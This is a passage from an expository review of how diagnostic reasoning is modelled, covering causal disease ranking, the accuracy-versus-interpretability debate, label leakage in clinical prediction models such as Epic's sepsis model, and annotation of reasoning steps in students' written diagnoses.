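Researchers can judge a model of reasoning on every cell of this table, but they judge a predictor only on the final diagnosis. A predictor that ruled out embolism because of the cough, then reinstated it when the scan report arrived, would still be scored as correct. Good reasoning can also precede a wrong guess. In the earlier D-dimer example, ordering the scan was the right decision for everyone who tested positive, although most of them had no embolism.

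The intermediate steps in the table are much harder to score than the final diagnosis. Hospitals record a final diagnosis for every stay, but seldom a ranked list of what the doctor suspected before reaching it, and two good doctors may order the same tests in a different sequence. This partly explains why researchers have concentrated on predicting the final diagnosis. Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2018) observed in *Challenges in the Automatic Analysis of Students' Diagnostic Reasoning* that earlier work on clinical text, including the memory network that uses Wikipedia, predicted diagnoses without considering the reasoning process. Sim and Chen (2025) made much the same criticism of medical language models in *Critique of impure reason*. They distinguish the "reasoning outcome", or conclusion, from the "reasoning behaviour", the flow of logic that leads to it, and report that the vast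 majority of models are developed with only the outcome in mind.

### Three meanings of "modelling the reasoning"

Even researchers who do look beyond the label may be attempting quite different things.

Some researchers want to describe how people reason. Schulz and colleagues asked medical students to explain in writing how they reached a diagnosis, then trained neural networks to find the passages in which a student proposes a hypothesis or evaluates evidence. Such a network succeeds if it marks the same passages as a human expert, and it does not make a diagnosis itself.

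Other researchers want a program to produce a rationale that clinicians would accept. The natural test is to ask clinicians whether the rationale is accurate, relevant and coherent.

A third aim is to compute the answer through steps that determine it, as MYCIN did. If its developers had deleted the rule linking an organism's stain and shape to *Bacteroides*, MYCIN would have assigned *Bacteroides* a different certainty. Researchers can test for this by altering a step and checking that the answer changes accordingly.

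Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, draw a related distinction between explanation and justification. An explanation describes why a reasoner reached a judgement, while a justification gives grounds for thinking the judgement is a good one. An acceptable rationale is a justification, but not necessarily an explanation.

A system can achieve any of these aims without the other two:

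| System | Describes how people reason | Gives a rationale clinicians would accept | Computes the answer through the stated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that marks reasoning steps in students' explanations | Yes | No | No |
| Language model that answers "embolism" because a scan was ordered, then lists the flight, the oestrogen and the fast heartbeat | No | Yes | No |
| Program with one rule, "if a lung scan was ordered, answer embolism", which it displays on request | No | No | Yes |

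The one-rule program's workings are fully visible, but any doctor would reject its reason. The language model's reasons could come from a textbook, but they had no part in producing its answer. A doctor who reads them learns that embolism is a defensible diagnosis for this woman, but not whether different findings would have changed the model's answer.

### Two programs with the same answer

Suppose that the woman's note lists her findings and ends with "CT pulmonary angiogram ordered", which is the scan that shows clots in the lung arteries. Two programs process the note, both answer "pulmonary embolism", and the scan later confirms it. Program A uses only the scan order. Program B uses five of her findings. Each calculates a score *z* and converts it with the sigmoid function:

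Program A: *z* = −2 + 4 × (scan ordered)

Program B: *z* = −3 + (sudden breathlessness) + (pain on breathing in) + (fast heartbeat) + (oestrogen) + (recent long flight)

Each item in brackets is 1 if it appears in the note and 0 if it does not. For the original note, both programs get *z* = 2 and an output of 0.88. (The weights are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and 0.88 is far above the woman's real chance of embolism. A real program would also need more than a scan order to be so confident, because most people who have the scan turn out not to have a clot.)

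One edit to the note could delete the scan order and leave everything else alone. A second could keep the order but replace the findings with those of a patient who hurt her chest lifting a suitcase. She has a normal heartbeat, is not short of breath, takes no oestrogen and has not flown, and the pain comes when the doctor presses on her ribs.

| Version of the note | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
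| Original | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Scan order deleted, findings unchanged | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Scan order kept, findings replaced | 0.88 | 0.05 |

The first edit recreates the situation an hour earlier, before anybody has thought of a clot, when the suggestion would be most useful to a doctor. Program A doesn't suggest a clot at that point because its prediction depended on the scan order, which reflected the doctor's own reasoning. After the second edit, Program A's prediction would support a scan that somebody had ordered for the wrong patient.

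Both edits are necessary because a third program could answer "embolism" if it finds either the scan order or the five findings. Neither edit alone would change its answer, so a researcher who tried only the first would mistake it for Program B. Editing the note also shows only which inputs affect the answer. Program B passes this test but is still just a predictor, because it adds up five numbers, does not evaluate pneumonia as an alternative and cannot suggest a test.

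Real programs have relied on clues no better than Program A's. A researcher in *Causality in digital medicine*, a 2021 discussion, describes neural networks trained to tell harmless skin lesions from cancerous ones. The networks treated bandages, which appeared in pictures of harmless lesions, as a feature of cancer.

*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of editing into the diagnosis itself. Several copies of a language model play medical specialists. Each changes selected findings in the case, and the system measures how far the model's confidence in a diagnosis shifts (the "Counterfactual Probability Gap"). The specialists use these shifts to challenge each other's diagnoses, and another copy acts as judge.

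For all seven models tested, the method had the highest average accuracy across three sets of cases. Its advantage over ordinary chain-of-thought prompting was 13.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, but only 2.2% for m1, a small medical model. On one set of emergency cases, whose labels were often as vague as "fever", showing a model a few worked examples sometimes did as well or better.

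Two licensed physicians, who co-wrote the study, also judged the written reasoning more coherent and trustworthy than ordinary chains of thought. Their ratings show that the rationale is acceptable, but not that it determined the answer. The confidence shifts are better evidence of what the model's answer depends on, but a large shift does not show that the model depends on the right things. For example, deleting the scan order would produce a very large shift in Program A.

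### Ranking diseases by what they would explain

Program B's findings are all associated with embolism, but an embolism causes only some of them. It causes breathlessness, for example, but not a long flight. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) argue in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* that diagnostic programs make mistakes because they ignore this difference.

Such programs usually rank diseases by posterior (or posttest) probability, written *P*(*D* | *E*) for a disease *D* and evidence *E*. Richens and colleagues instead define diagnosis as identifying the diseases most likely to be causing the patient's symptoms. In their example, an elderly smoker has chest pain, nausea and fatigue. He may well have emphysema, a chronic lung disease common among smokers. But it probably did not cause these symptoms, and a good doctor would suggest something like angina,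 chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart. Smoking is a confounder here because it makes both emphysema and heart disease more likely, so emphysema and chest pain tend to occur in the same people even if neither causes the other.

Richens and colleagues want a measure with three properties. A disease's score should be proportional to its posterior probability, it should be zero if the disease cannot cause any of the symptoms, and it should be higher for a disease that explains more of them. Posterior probability has only the first property. One measure that has all three is the expected disablement, which is the number of present symptoms that we would expect to disappear if somebody cured the disease:

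E_dis(*D*, *E*) = Σ |*S*₊ \ *S*′₊| × *P*(*S*′ | *E*, do(*D* = false))

Here *S*₊ is the set of symptoms the patient has, *S*′ is one possible state of the symptoms after the imagined cure, and *S*′₊ is the set still present in that state. The term |*S*₊ \ *S*′₊| is the number of symptoms the cure removes, and the sum covers every possible *S*′. The "do" means that we switch off the disease without changing the patient's other diseases. If a cure would remove two symptoms with probability 0.3, one with probability 0.2 and none with probability 0.5, the expected disablement is 0.8.

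To calculate this, a program needs a model of how diseases produce symptoms. Richens and colleagues use a "noisy-OR" model, in which each disease that is present can independently produce a symptom, and the symptom appears if at least one of them does. The letter λ stands for the probability that a disease fails to produce the symptom. A "leak" term accounts for causes outside the model.

This example uses invented figures for 1,000 elderly smokers. Half have emphysema and 50 have angina, and the two diseases are independent in this group. Angina causes chest pain in 80% of those who have it (λ = 0.2), emphysema never causes it, and other causes produce it in 10% of everyone in the group.

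Angina therefore causes pain in 40 of the 50 patients who have it. Four of those 40 also have another cause of pain, and so does one of the other ten.

| | Patients | With chest pain | Pain would go if angina were cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angina | 50 | 41 | 36 |
| No angina | 950 | 95 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 136 | 36 |

Of the 136 patients in pain, 68 have emphysema and 41 have angina. Ranked by posterior probability, emphysema comes first with 50%, ahead of angina with 30%. But curing emphysema would not relieve anyone's pain, so its expected disablement is 0. For angina it is 36 ÷ 136, or about 0.26, and angina moves to the top. The same figure follows from the probabilities:

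*P*(angina) × (1 − λ) × (1 − leak) ÷ *P*(pain) = 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9 ÷ 0.136 ≈ 0.26

*Counterfactual diagnosis* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2019), an earlier version of the work, sets out the general procedure in three steps. "Abduction" uses the evidence to update the probabilities of the hidden causes, which here means keeping only the 136 patients in pain and noting what is causing it in each. "Action" switches angina off. "Prediction" works out who would still be in pain. Five of the 41 angina patients would still be in pain, because something else is also causing it.

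A second measure, expected sufficiency, switches off every cause except the disease in question and counts the symptoms that remain. For angina this gives 40 ÷ 136, or 0.29. The two measures performed almost identically in the tests.

For those tests, doctors wrote 1,671 vignettes, which are short invented cases. The researchers ranked the possible diseases for each vignette by posterior probability and by the new measures, using the same disease model. The causal ranking placed the correct disease higher in 24.7% of the vignettes and lower in 1.9%. For very rare diseases, it ranked the correct disease higher in 32.9% of vignettes. The accuracy of the top suggestion rose by just 2.5%, so most of the benefit was further down the list.

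The researchers also compared the rankings with 44 doctors, cutting each program's list to the length of the doctor's. The doctors' lists contained the correct disease in 71.4% of cases, the posterior ranking in 72.5% and the causal ranking in 77.3%. The causal ranking did at least as well as 33 of the 44 doctors, even though only the doctors received the free-text case notes. These figures predate current language models, and invented cases are tidier than real ones. The researchers all worked for Babylon Health, a company that used disease models of this kind for diagnosis and triage. The article originally declared no competing interests. Richens, Lee and Johri (2021) corrected this in *Author Correction* and also made the data and code public.

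The comparison is still useful because only the ranking rule differed. Ranking diseases by what they would explain gave better lists than ranking them by probability. The method's steps also determine its answer, so it achieves the third aim described above. Richens and colleagues also claim that the method is closer to how clinicians reason, but their accuracy figures cannot show this. They support the claim mainly with philosophical and medical writing about diagnosis, and they did not study how the 44 doctors reached their answers. The method also ranks all the diseases at once, without choosing what to test next.

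Its results depend on the accuracy of its causal model, which relied partly on doctors' estimates. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that data alone generally cannot determine what would have happened after a cure. In the small case above, emphysema scored zero because the model contained no link from emphysema to chest pain. Emphysema can cause chest pain by leading to a collapsed lung, but a program without that link would never identify emphysema as the explanation.

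### Is validated accuracy enough?

Someone might answer that none of this matters if a program is right often enough. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known version of this argument in 2019. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Being able to explain a decision is good evidence that the decision is right only where people understand the relevant causes well, as engineers do with bridges.
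2. In medicine they often do not. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain.
3. Convincing theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would prevent recurrence. Trials eventually proved the theory wrong.
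4. Researchers can measure how accurate a program is without understanding how it works.
5. A less accurate program makes more mistakes, and these harm patients unless some other benefit makes up for them.

London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, nobody should reject a well-tested program merely because a less accurate one is easier to understand. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice", a phrase that Hatherley and colleagues quote before replying.

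The premise about unexplained medicine is hard to dispute. Hatherley and colleagues add examples from the literature, including penicillin and paracetamol, which doctors used for decades before anyone understood them, and electroconvulsive therapy, which is very effective for severe depression although nobody knows why. Doctors also cannot always say how they reached a judgement, and may invent reasons afterwards. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) compare unexplainable programs with "idiopathic" diagnoses, in which doctors name a condition without knowing its cause. They find a compelling case against opaque programs that act on their own, but not against every program that lacks an explanation.

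Hatherley and colleagues accept that these parallels refute the argument for a total ban on opaque programs, but reply that a program doctors can understand may still be better.

A drug and a program can fail in different ways, which weakens the parallel. Aspirin relieves pain by the same chemistry in every hospital, whether or not anyone understands it. Program A depends on when doctors order scans, so it will get worse if a hospital starts scanning more freely. This worry is realistic, since Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, cite studies in which programs for detecting pneumonia on X-rays had learned features of particular hospitals instead of signs of disease. London proposes testing programs on data from varied settings and continuing to check them after they enter use. That would catch the failure, though possibly only after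 some patients had received a wrong diagnosis. Anyone who knew that Program A relied on scan orders could predict the failure.

In a well-known case, patients admitted with pneumonia died less often if they also had asthma, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A program trained on such records learns that asthma lowers the risk of death. Richens and colleagues call this conclusion dangerous, since it could lead doctors to give asthma patients less treatment when they need more. London answers that the program correctly predicts who is likely to die under current care, and that the mistake is to use it to decide who needs care. Both points are sound. Whether a patient would die without the extra treatment is a counterfactual question, like the one about curing angina, and a program can be accurate on past records without being able to answer it.

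Hatherley and colleagues also object that accuracy is not the same as benefit to patients. A program helps only if clinicians act on it, and people are more inclined to reject advice from an algorithm they find opaque. Suppose that doctors alone are right in 80% of cases. An opaque program is right in 92%, but doctors follow it only 40% of the time. A clearer program is right in 88%, and they follow it 80% of the time. If they choose at random when to follow it, the results are

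opaque program: 0.4 × 92% + 0.6 × 80% = 84.8%

clearer program: 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 80% = 86.4%

The less accurate program does more good. London can accept this, having allowed that benefits can make up for lower accuracy and called for trials that measure patients' health. The disagreement is then a factual one about how doctors respond to opaque and explained programs, a question researchers have studied in experiments.

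Doctors may not have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who considers the trade-off a myth, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of test results. If an interpretable program is just as accurate, London has no reason to oppose it. Clinical notes are a harder case because they are not structured this way.

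Toma and Yusupov raise a different problem. Accuracy describes a population, so a doctor with a positive result still does not know whether this patient is one of the errors. In their example, a pneumonia program has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 15% of patients have pneumonia, Bayes' rule gives a patient with a positive result a 63% chance of having it. Toma and Yusupov acknowledge that this is useful information about the individual, though it is not certainty. D-dimer tests and every doctor's opinion also leave uncertainty, so it is not a special reason to reject opaque programs. Reasons could help a doctor spot an individual error, as when Program A suggests embolism for the woman who hurt her chest lifting a suitcase, but only if those reasons actually produced the answer. A fluent rationale for embolism that played no part in producing the answer would make the mistake harder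 to notice.

According to *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, a 2023 editorial, Pierce and colleagues argue that accuracy is enough to justify decisions in daily practice, and that the best reason to want causal explanations is that they could improve the care of future patients.

London's argument supports using a program only for the specific task on which researchers have validated it. If a program has been tested only on naming diseases from complete notes, nobody has yet shown that it can work from a triage note, keep embolism on the list when a cough points to pneumonia, or choose between a D-dimer test and a scan. If a hospital wants help with those decisions, London's standard requires researchers to test the program on them first.

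## Why can a high score for predicting diagnoses from notes mislead?

A patient's record describes both the patient's condition and what clinicians thought about it. A program can score highly by using only what the clinicians thought, but it is then little help to a clinician who hasn't had those thoughts yet.

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan et al., 2021) distinguishes data that a clinician's decision creates, such as a prescription or an unusual test order, from data that would exist anyway, such as a routine pulse reading. A single test can supply both, because the order comes from the clinician and the result comes from the patient's body. Sometimes the order is more informative than the result, because doctors seldom order a blood count in the middle of the night for someone who looks well. The paper cites research in which patients with normal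 white blood cell counts from tests at unusual times had worse three-year survival than patients with abnormal counts.

Clinical notes contain the same clues in words, such as the scan order that Program A relied on. A phrase like "findings consistent with PE" nearly states the diagnosis. If the label is a billing code, coders assigned it from the same notes, so a program that learns to predict it is partly learning to do the coders' job.

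### A program that looks for heparin

Take an invented set of 1,000 notes from finished hospital stays, 100 of which concern pulmonary embolism. A program flags every note that records "heparin started". Heparin is a blood thinner that doctors give for embolism, among other things. The program catches 90 of the 100 embolisms and raises 30 false alarms, for patients who received the drug for another reason. The same program could also run on the notes that nurses wrote about these 1,000 patients at triage:

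| | Finished notes | Triage notes |
|---|---|---|
| Embolisms caught | 90 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| False alarms | 30 of 900 | 0 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 90% |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.50 |

(For a yes-or-no flag, AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which here are 90% and 96.7%.)

At triage, nobody has prescribed heparin yet, so the program flags no patients. Its accuracy is still 90%, because 900 of the 1,000 patients have no embolism. A researcher who had only the finished notes would see only the first column and might reasonably think the program was ready for the emergency department.

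A heparin entry in the notes is label leakage because it reveals the diagnosis of embolism and is not yet in the record when a doctor needs the prediction. A shortcut tied to one hospital is a different fault. Suppose a hospital runs a clot clinic whose referral letters all have the same printed heading. The heading is already in the record at triage and does predict embolism at that hospital, but it doesn't help predict it anywhere else.

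The label can also be wrong. If the code stands for a "probable" embolism that no scan confirmed, a program that correctly finds no embolism is marked wrong. Suppose 10 of the 100 embolism labels were wrong in this way. A program that was always right would appear to miss 10% of embolisms. The heparin program would probably be marked right on most of those 10 cases, because doctors give heparin when they suspect an embolism.

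A check for one of these faults can miss another. For example, the heparin program would score about as well at a second hospital, because doctors there also treat embolism with blood thinners.

### How much models have learned from clinicians' actions

The best-known evidence comes from structured data (coded entries and measurements) rather than text. Most of the models involved are now of historical interest, and they predict outcomes such as death more often than they predict diagnoses.

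Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained neural networks on billing charges from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. A charge shows that a hospital ran a troponin test, which detects heart damage, but not the result. Using demographic details, the circumstances of admission and the first day's charges, the networks predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, a long stay with 0.82 and readmission within 30 days with 0.71. A published benchmark that used full records, including notes and test results, had reached 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77 for the same outcomes.

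So a model could get close to the benchmark without using any test results. Models with only the demographic and admission details already captured most of the signal, so clinicians' actions do not explain all of this. The benchmark also came from different patients, at two hospitals. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model should beat their scores before anyone claims that it can guide decisions about individual patients.

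The asthma and pneumonia case, which London and Richens and colleagues interpret differently, comes from a mid-1990s project described by Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. But a rule-based program had learned the misleading link between asthma and a lower risk of death, which arose because patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same link and worried that they might have learned other misleading ones that nobody could see, so they chose logistic regression.

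Caruana and colleagues then fitted a newer type of readable model to structured data on 14,199 of the pneumonia patients. It again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because they too get care earlier. Since each feature has its own term in the model, an expert can delete the asthma term or change its sign.

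In the asthma example, the label (death or survival) depended on treatment given after the patient arrived. Doctors know about the asthma on arrival, so it does not leak the label, and removing late entries from the record would not have helped.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from structured data. Its fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed*. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. They defined sepsis differently from Epic, which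 had used billing codes. One of the researchers called that definition imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at the same medical centre to find out when the model's good predictions occurred:

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were correct |
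|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order suggesting that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians placed one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. Until then, the model did no better than chance.

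Part of the fall occurs because a model has less data earlier in a stay. The score of a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders as inputs also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. But the score of Epic's model, whose inputs included antibiotics, fell further.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only predictions made before the clinicians' first relevant order, the AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90. This is good evidence that the new version does more than follow clinicians. But the researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. They therefore recorded patients whose sepsis everybody missed,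 who most need a warning, as free of sepsis.

Scoring can also rely on hindsight. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. With one common method, they took a single score per stay, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86, but nobody can pick out those eight hours without knowing when sepsis will start. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, the AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The Boston hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients. In the larger study, where the four health systems had made that adjustment, the AUC for individual predictions was 0.75 to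 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon.

### Leakage in the text of notes

Text is harder to clean than a table of orders because a note can reveal a diagnosis without naming it. Deleting the names of diseases, as Prakash and colleagues did, removes only the most obvious clues. In *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis*, an April 2026 study, researchers classified patients using discharge summaries in which a keyword search found no explicit diagnosis of heart failure. They still list leakage as a limitation because the summaries contained late findings such as "Depression of left ventricular systolic function". They add that a cardiologist would also need to interpret such findings, so it is unclear how much the clues inflated the score.

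Hiding the names of diagnoses can even make them easier to predict. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that text classifiers gave the correct answer for 49.1% of ordinary summaries and for 52.5% of summaries in which a placeholder replaced each diagnosis term. The placeholders probably helped by showing where and how often the doctors had named the diagnosis.

The same audit found that hindsight also affected simulated cases, where a language model supplies the test results. Real patients sometimes have a normal result where their disease usually produces an abnormal one. A model given the diagnosis and a retrospective profile of the patient changed 61% of these normal results to the typical abnormal finding, versus 39% in the comparison condition. These changes may make the simulated case easier to diagnose than the real patient was.

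Even notes written before an event can reveal it. In *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients would go home the day after spine surgery, using only notes from before the decision. Staff plan a discharge before it happens, so those notes can refer to it. The researchers trained a language model on the notes, identified the words that most affected its predictions, and masked those that were also on a list of discharge terms, so any hint not on the list would remain. Masking's effect on performance is hard to judge because the proportion of next-day discharges seems to differ between the results before and after masking.

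The equivalent for diagnosis would be an admission note containing "worried about PE" (pulmonary embolism). If a program runs after the doctor has written those words, it can legitimately use them, and this isn't leakage. But its prediction may tell the doctor nothing new.

### Billing codes as clues and as labels

Some researchers give a model the billing codes themselves, which coders finalise only after discharge. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV, the successor to the MIMIC-III database, to predict death in hospital from only the codes of the same stay. Its three models had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.98, and their strongest predictors included the codes for brain death and palliative care. The paper also reviewed 92 published studies that used MIMIC data to predict events within a stay. Of these,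 37 used codes from the same stay as inputs, although the database's documentation warns against this.

Codes are also unreliable as labels. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a 2025 guide, they can omit a disease, overstate it, or record a diagnosis that doctors considered before deciding on another. They usually don't show when the diagnosis was made.

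In *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2021), doctors checked 20 notes. In 60% of them, the text pointed to a diagnosis or procedure that had no code. In 85%, the program had made at least one "false" prediction that the doctors considered medically reasonable. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the program's errors were errors in the labels.

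A label can also identify the right disease but give the wrong time for it. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset of sepsis under the standard definition. A model could therefore be scored as predicting sepsis three hours early when its warning came four hours after clinicians would have started treatment.

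### What the remedies leave unsolved

The obvious remedy for leakage is to discard everything added to the record after the moment of decision. To do this, researchers have to know when each entry became available. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time at which the hospital's system stored it, because other dates can be misleading. For instance, a "present on admission" mark doesn't show that a code was available at admission, because coders add the mark after they have assigned the code. The remaining record also still includes any suspected diagnosis that someone had already written down.

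A wider gap between the input data and the diagnosis is safer but changes what the model predicts. *Unveiling the gap in heart failure* (2026), a Brazilian study of structured data, discarded all data from the 12 months before each patient's diagnosis. That removes the diagnostic work-up, along with the symptoms that brought the patient to a doctor. The resulting model estimates who will develop heart failure, which does little to explain why a patient is breathless today.

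A newer approach uses a language model to search for leaks. In *VeriDx* (2026), a model checks whether the patient description directly states the final diagnosis, and the system deletes any phrase that does. This check can miss a drug or test order that only implies the diagnosis.

Van Aken and colleagues had only discharge summaries, because too few real admission notes were publicly available. They kept only the sections that describe what clinicians know on arrival, such as the complaint, medical history, current medicines and physical examination. This produced 48,745 simulated admission notes of about 400 words each. Their best model predicted 1,266 groups of billing codes with an AUC of 0.835, compared with 0.759 for a simple method based on word counts.

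Most of the coded diseases were already mentioned in the admission text, usually because they were chronic or because another department had identified them. The model's AUC was 0.871 for diagnoses mentioned in the text and 0.824 for the others, so it did more than copy. But a disease that isn't mentioned may still be obvious from the list of medicines. This text also came from documents that doctors completed at the end of the stay, so it sometimes included phrases showing that the patient had died, which the researchers had to filter out before they could predict mortality. The doctors had also chosen which early findings to keep, and filtering could not remove the effect of that choice.

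Testing a model at other hospitals is the natural way to check for local shortcuts. Van Aken and colleagues tested their models, without further training, on 1,118 notes from another collection, and the AUC for five diagnoses was 0.81 to 0.82. The sepsis studies found larger differences between sites. To catch 60% of cases, the second Epic model needed an alert threshold of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a threshold copied from another site could miss many patients or produce too many alerts. But testing at another hospital will not reveal leakage that occurs at every hospital, as with heparin.

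Testing forward in time means training a program on older records and testing it on newer ones. This shows whether the program still works when patients, treatments and coding change, but it does not reliably expose leakage. Ramadan and colleagues split their data by admission date, and the billing codes still predicted death almost perfectly because the later records were also complete.

A live test is stricter because the model can't use codes and prescriptions that haven't been entered yet. However, live alerts can influence the label. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to count as a case of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, although the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new model was introduced. The Boston hospitals avoided the problem by hiding the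 model's scores from clinicians, but that kind of test cannot show whether the alerts would help anyone.

### When following the clinicians is good enough

A prediction that relies on clinicians' behaviour can still be useful if it doesn't need to identify a diagnosis before they suspect it. A hospital that wants to count last year's embolisms could use the heparin program and have someone check 120 notes instead of 1,000, though it would miss 10 cases. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using such models to plan staffing and beds, where managers need a forecast for a whole ward and do not mind that it reflects what the doctors already think. In a talk about the pneumonia model, Caruana (2022) argued, much as London did, that the model suits a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

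Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also describe a use in patient care. Suppose a patient has had a scan of the lung arteries. A model based on the doctor's subsequent actions puts the patient at low risk, but a separate program that reads the scan puts the patient at high risk. Either the program has misread the image or the doctor has missed something, possibly an embolism, so someone should look at the scan again.

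## How can the steps of diagnostic reasoning be identified in what people write?

Hospital records show what clinicians did and often what they suspected, but they rarely include the reasoning that connects the two. Schulz and colleagues (AAAI 2019) trained neural networks to mark the reasoning steps in explanations written by medical students and trainee teachers.

Schulz and colleagues cite two works to support their criticism that earlier language processing ignored the reasoning process. The criticism fits the memory network that used Wikipedia, but it fits the 2009 review by Demner-Fushman, Chapman and McDonald less well, because that review covers decision support in general, including programs that extract findings without naming a disease. The criticism also applies only to programs that process free text, since MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 had represented hypotheses and evidence decades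 earlier. Schulz and colleagues also acknowledge two earlier studies that automatically sorted phrases into reasoning steps. In those studies, the texts were already divided into phrases and the data were not public.

### Four kinds of reasoning step

Educational psychologists call such steps epistemic activities. They proposed a list of eight in 2014, and Schulz and colleagues used the four most common in written diagnoses. Suppose a student writes this about the woman from the flight: "I first considered pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. I then checked the X-ray and the blood results. The X-ray was clear and her D-dimer was raised. In the end I decided on an embolism because the scan showed a clot."

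| Activity | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generating hypotheses | Deriving possible answers to the problem | "I first considered pneumonia and pulmonary embolism" |
| Generating evidence | Obtaining evidence, for example by observation or deduction | "I then checked the X-ray and the blood results" |
| Evaluating evidence | Judging whether, and how strongly, evidence supports an answer | "The X-ray was clear and her D-dimer was raised"; "because the scan showed a clot" |
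| Drawing conclusions | Weighing evidence and knowledge to reach a final answer | "In the end I decided on an embolism because the scan showed a clot" |

The clause about the scan appears twice because it is evidence and also part of the conclusion.

Schulz and colleagues had to loosen two of these definitions. The students received all the test results with the case, so they could not order tests. The researchers therefore counted a student as generating evidence if they wrote about looking something up or recalling medical knowledge. Many students also did not say how strongly a finding supported a disease, so the researchers counted any mention of a finding as evaluating it, assuming the student had picked it out as relevant. Under this rule, "The X-ray was clear" is an evaluation, even though the student has not said which disease it counts against.

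### Labelling 1,200 explanations

The students worked on invented cases, eight in medicine and eight in teaching. Medical students received a patient's history and test results. Trainee teachers received a pupil's grades, observations of the pupil's behaviour and a transcript of a meeting with the parents. Both groups then answered "What is the diagnosis?" and "How did you come up with this diagnosis?" They wrote 650 medical and 550 teaching texts, all in German. The medical texts averaged 64 words and punctuation marks.

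Five annotators labelled the medical texts and four labelled the teaching texts. They could mark passages of any length, including overlapping ones. In each subject, all the annotators labelled the same 150 texts, and each then labelled another 100 alone. The reference labels for 500 of the 650 medical texts are therefore one person's judgement.

On the shared medical texts, a label was kept if four of the five annotators had marked exactly the same passage in the same way. The annotators discussed the other 517 annotations and chose a different label for a fifth of them than a three-to-two vote would have produced.

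Schulz and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

| | Medicine | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Location of steps, ignoring their type | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Evaluating evidence | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Generating evidence | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Generating hypotheses | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Drawing conclusions | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The annotators agreed well on where the steps were, but less well on what kind of step each one was. Hypotheses and conclusions are easy to confuse because both name a disease and differ in how sure the student was. "An embolism seemed likely" could be either. When Schulz and colleagues treated the two as one category, agreement in medicine rose to 0.71. Merging categories does not automatically raise agreement, which stayed at 0.56 when they merged generating evidence with drawing conclusions.

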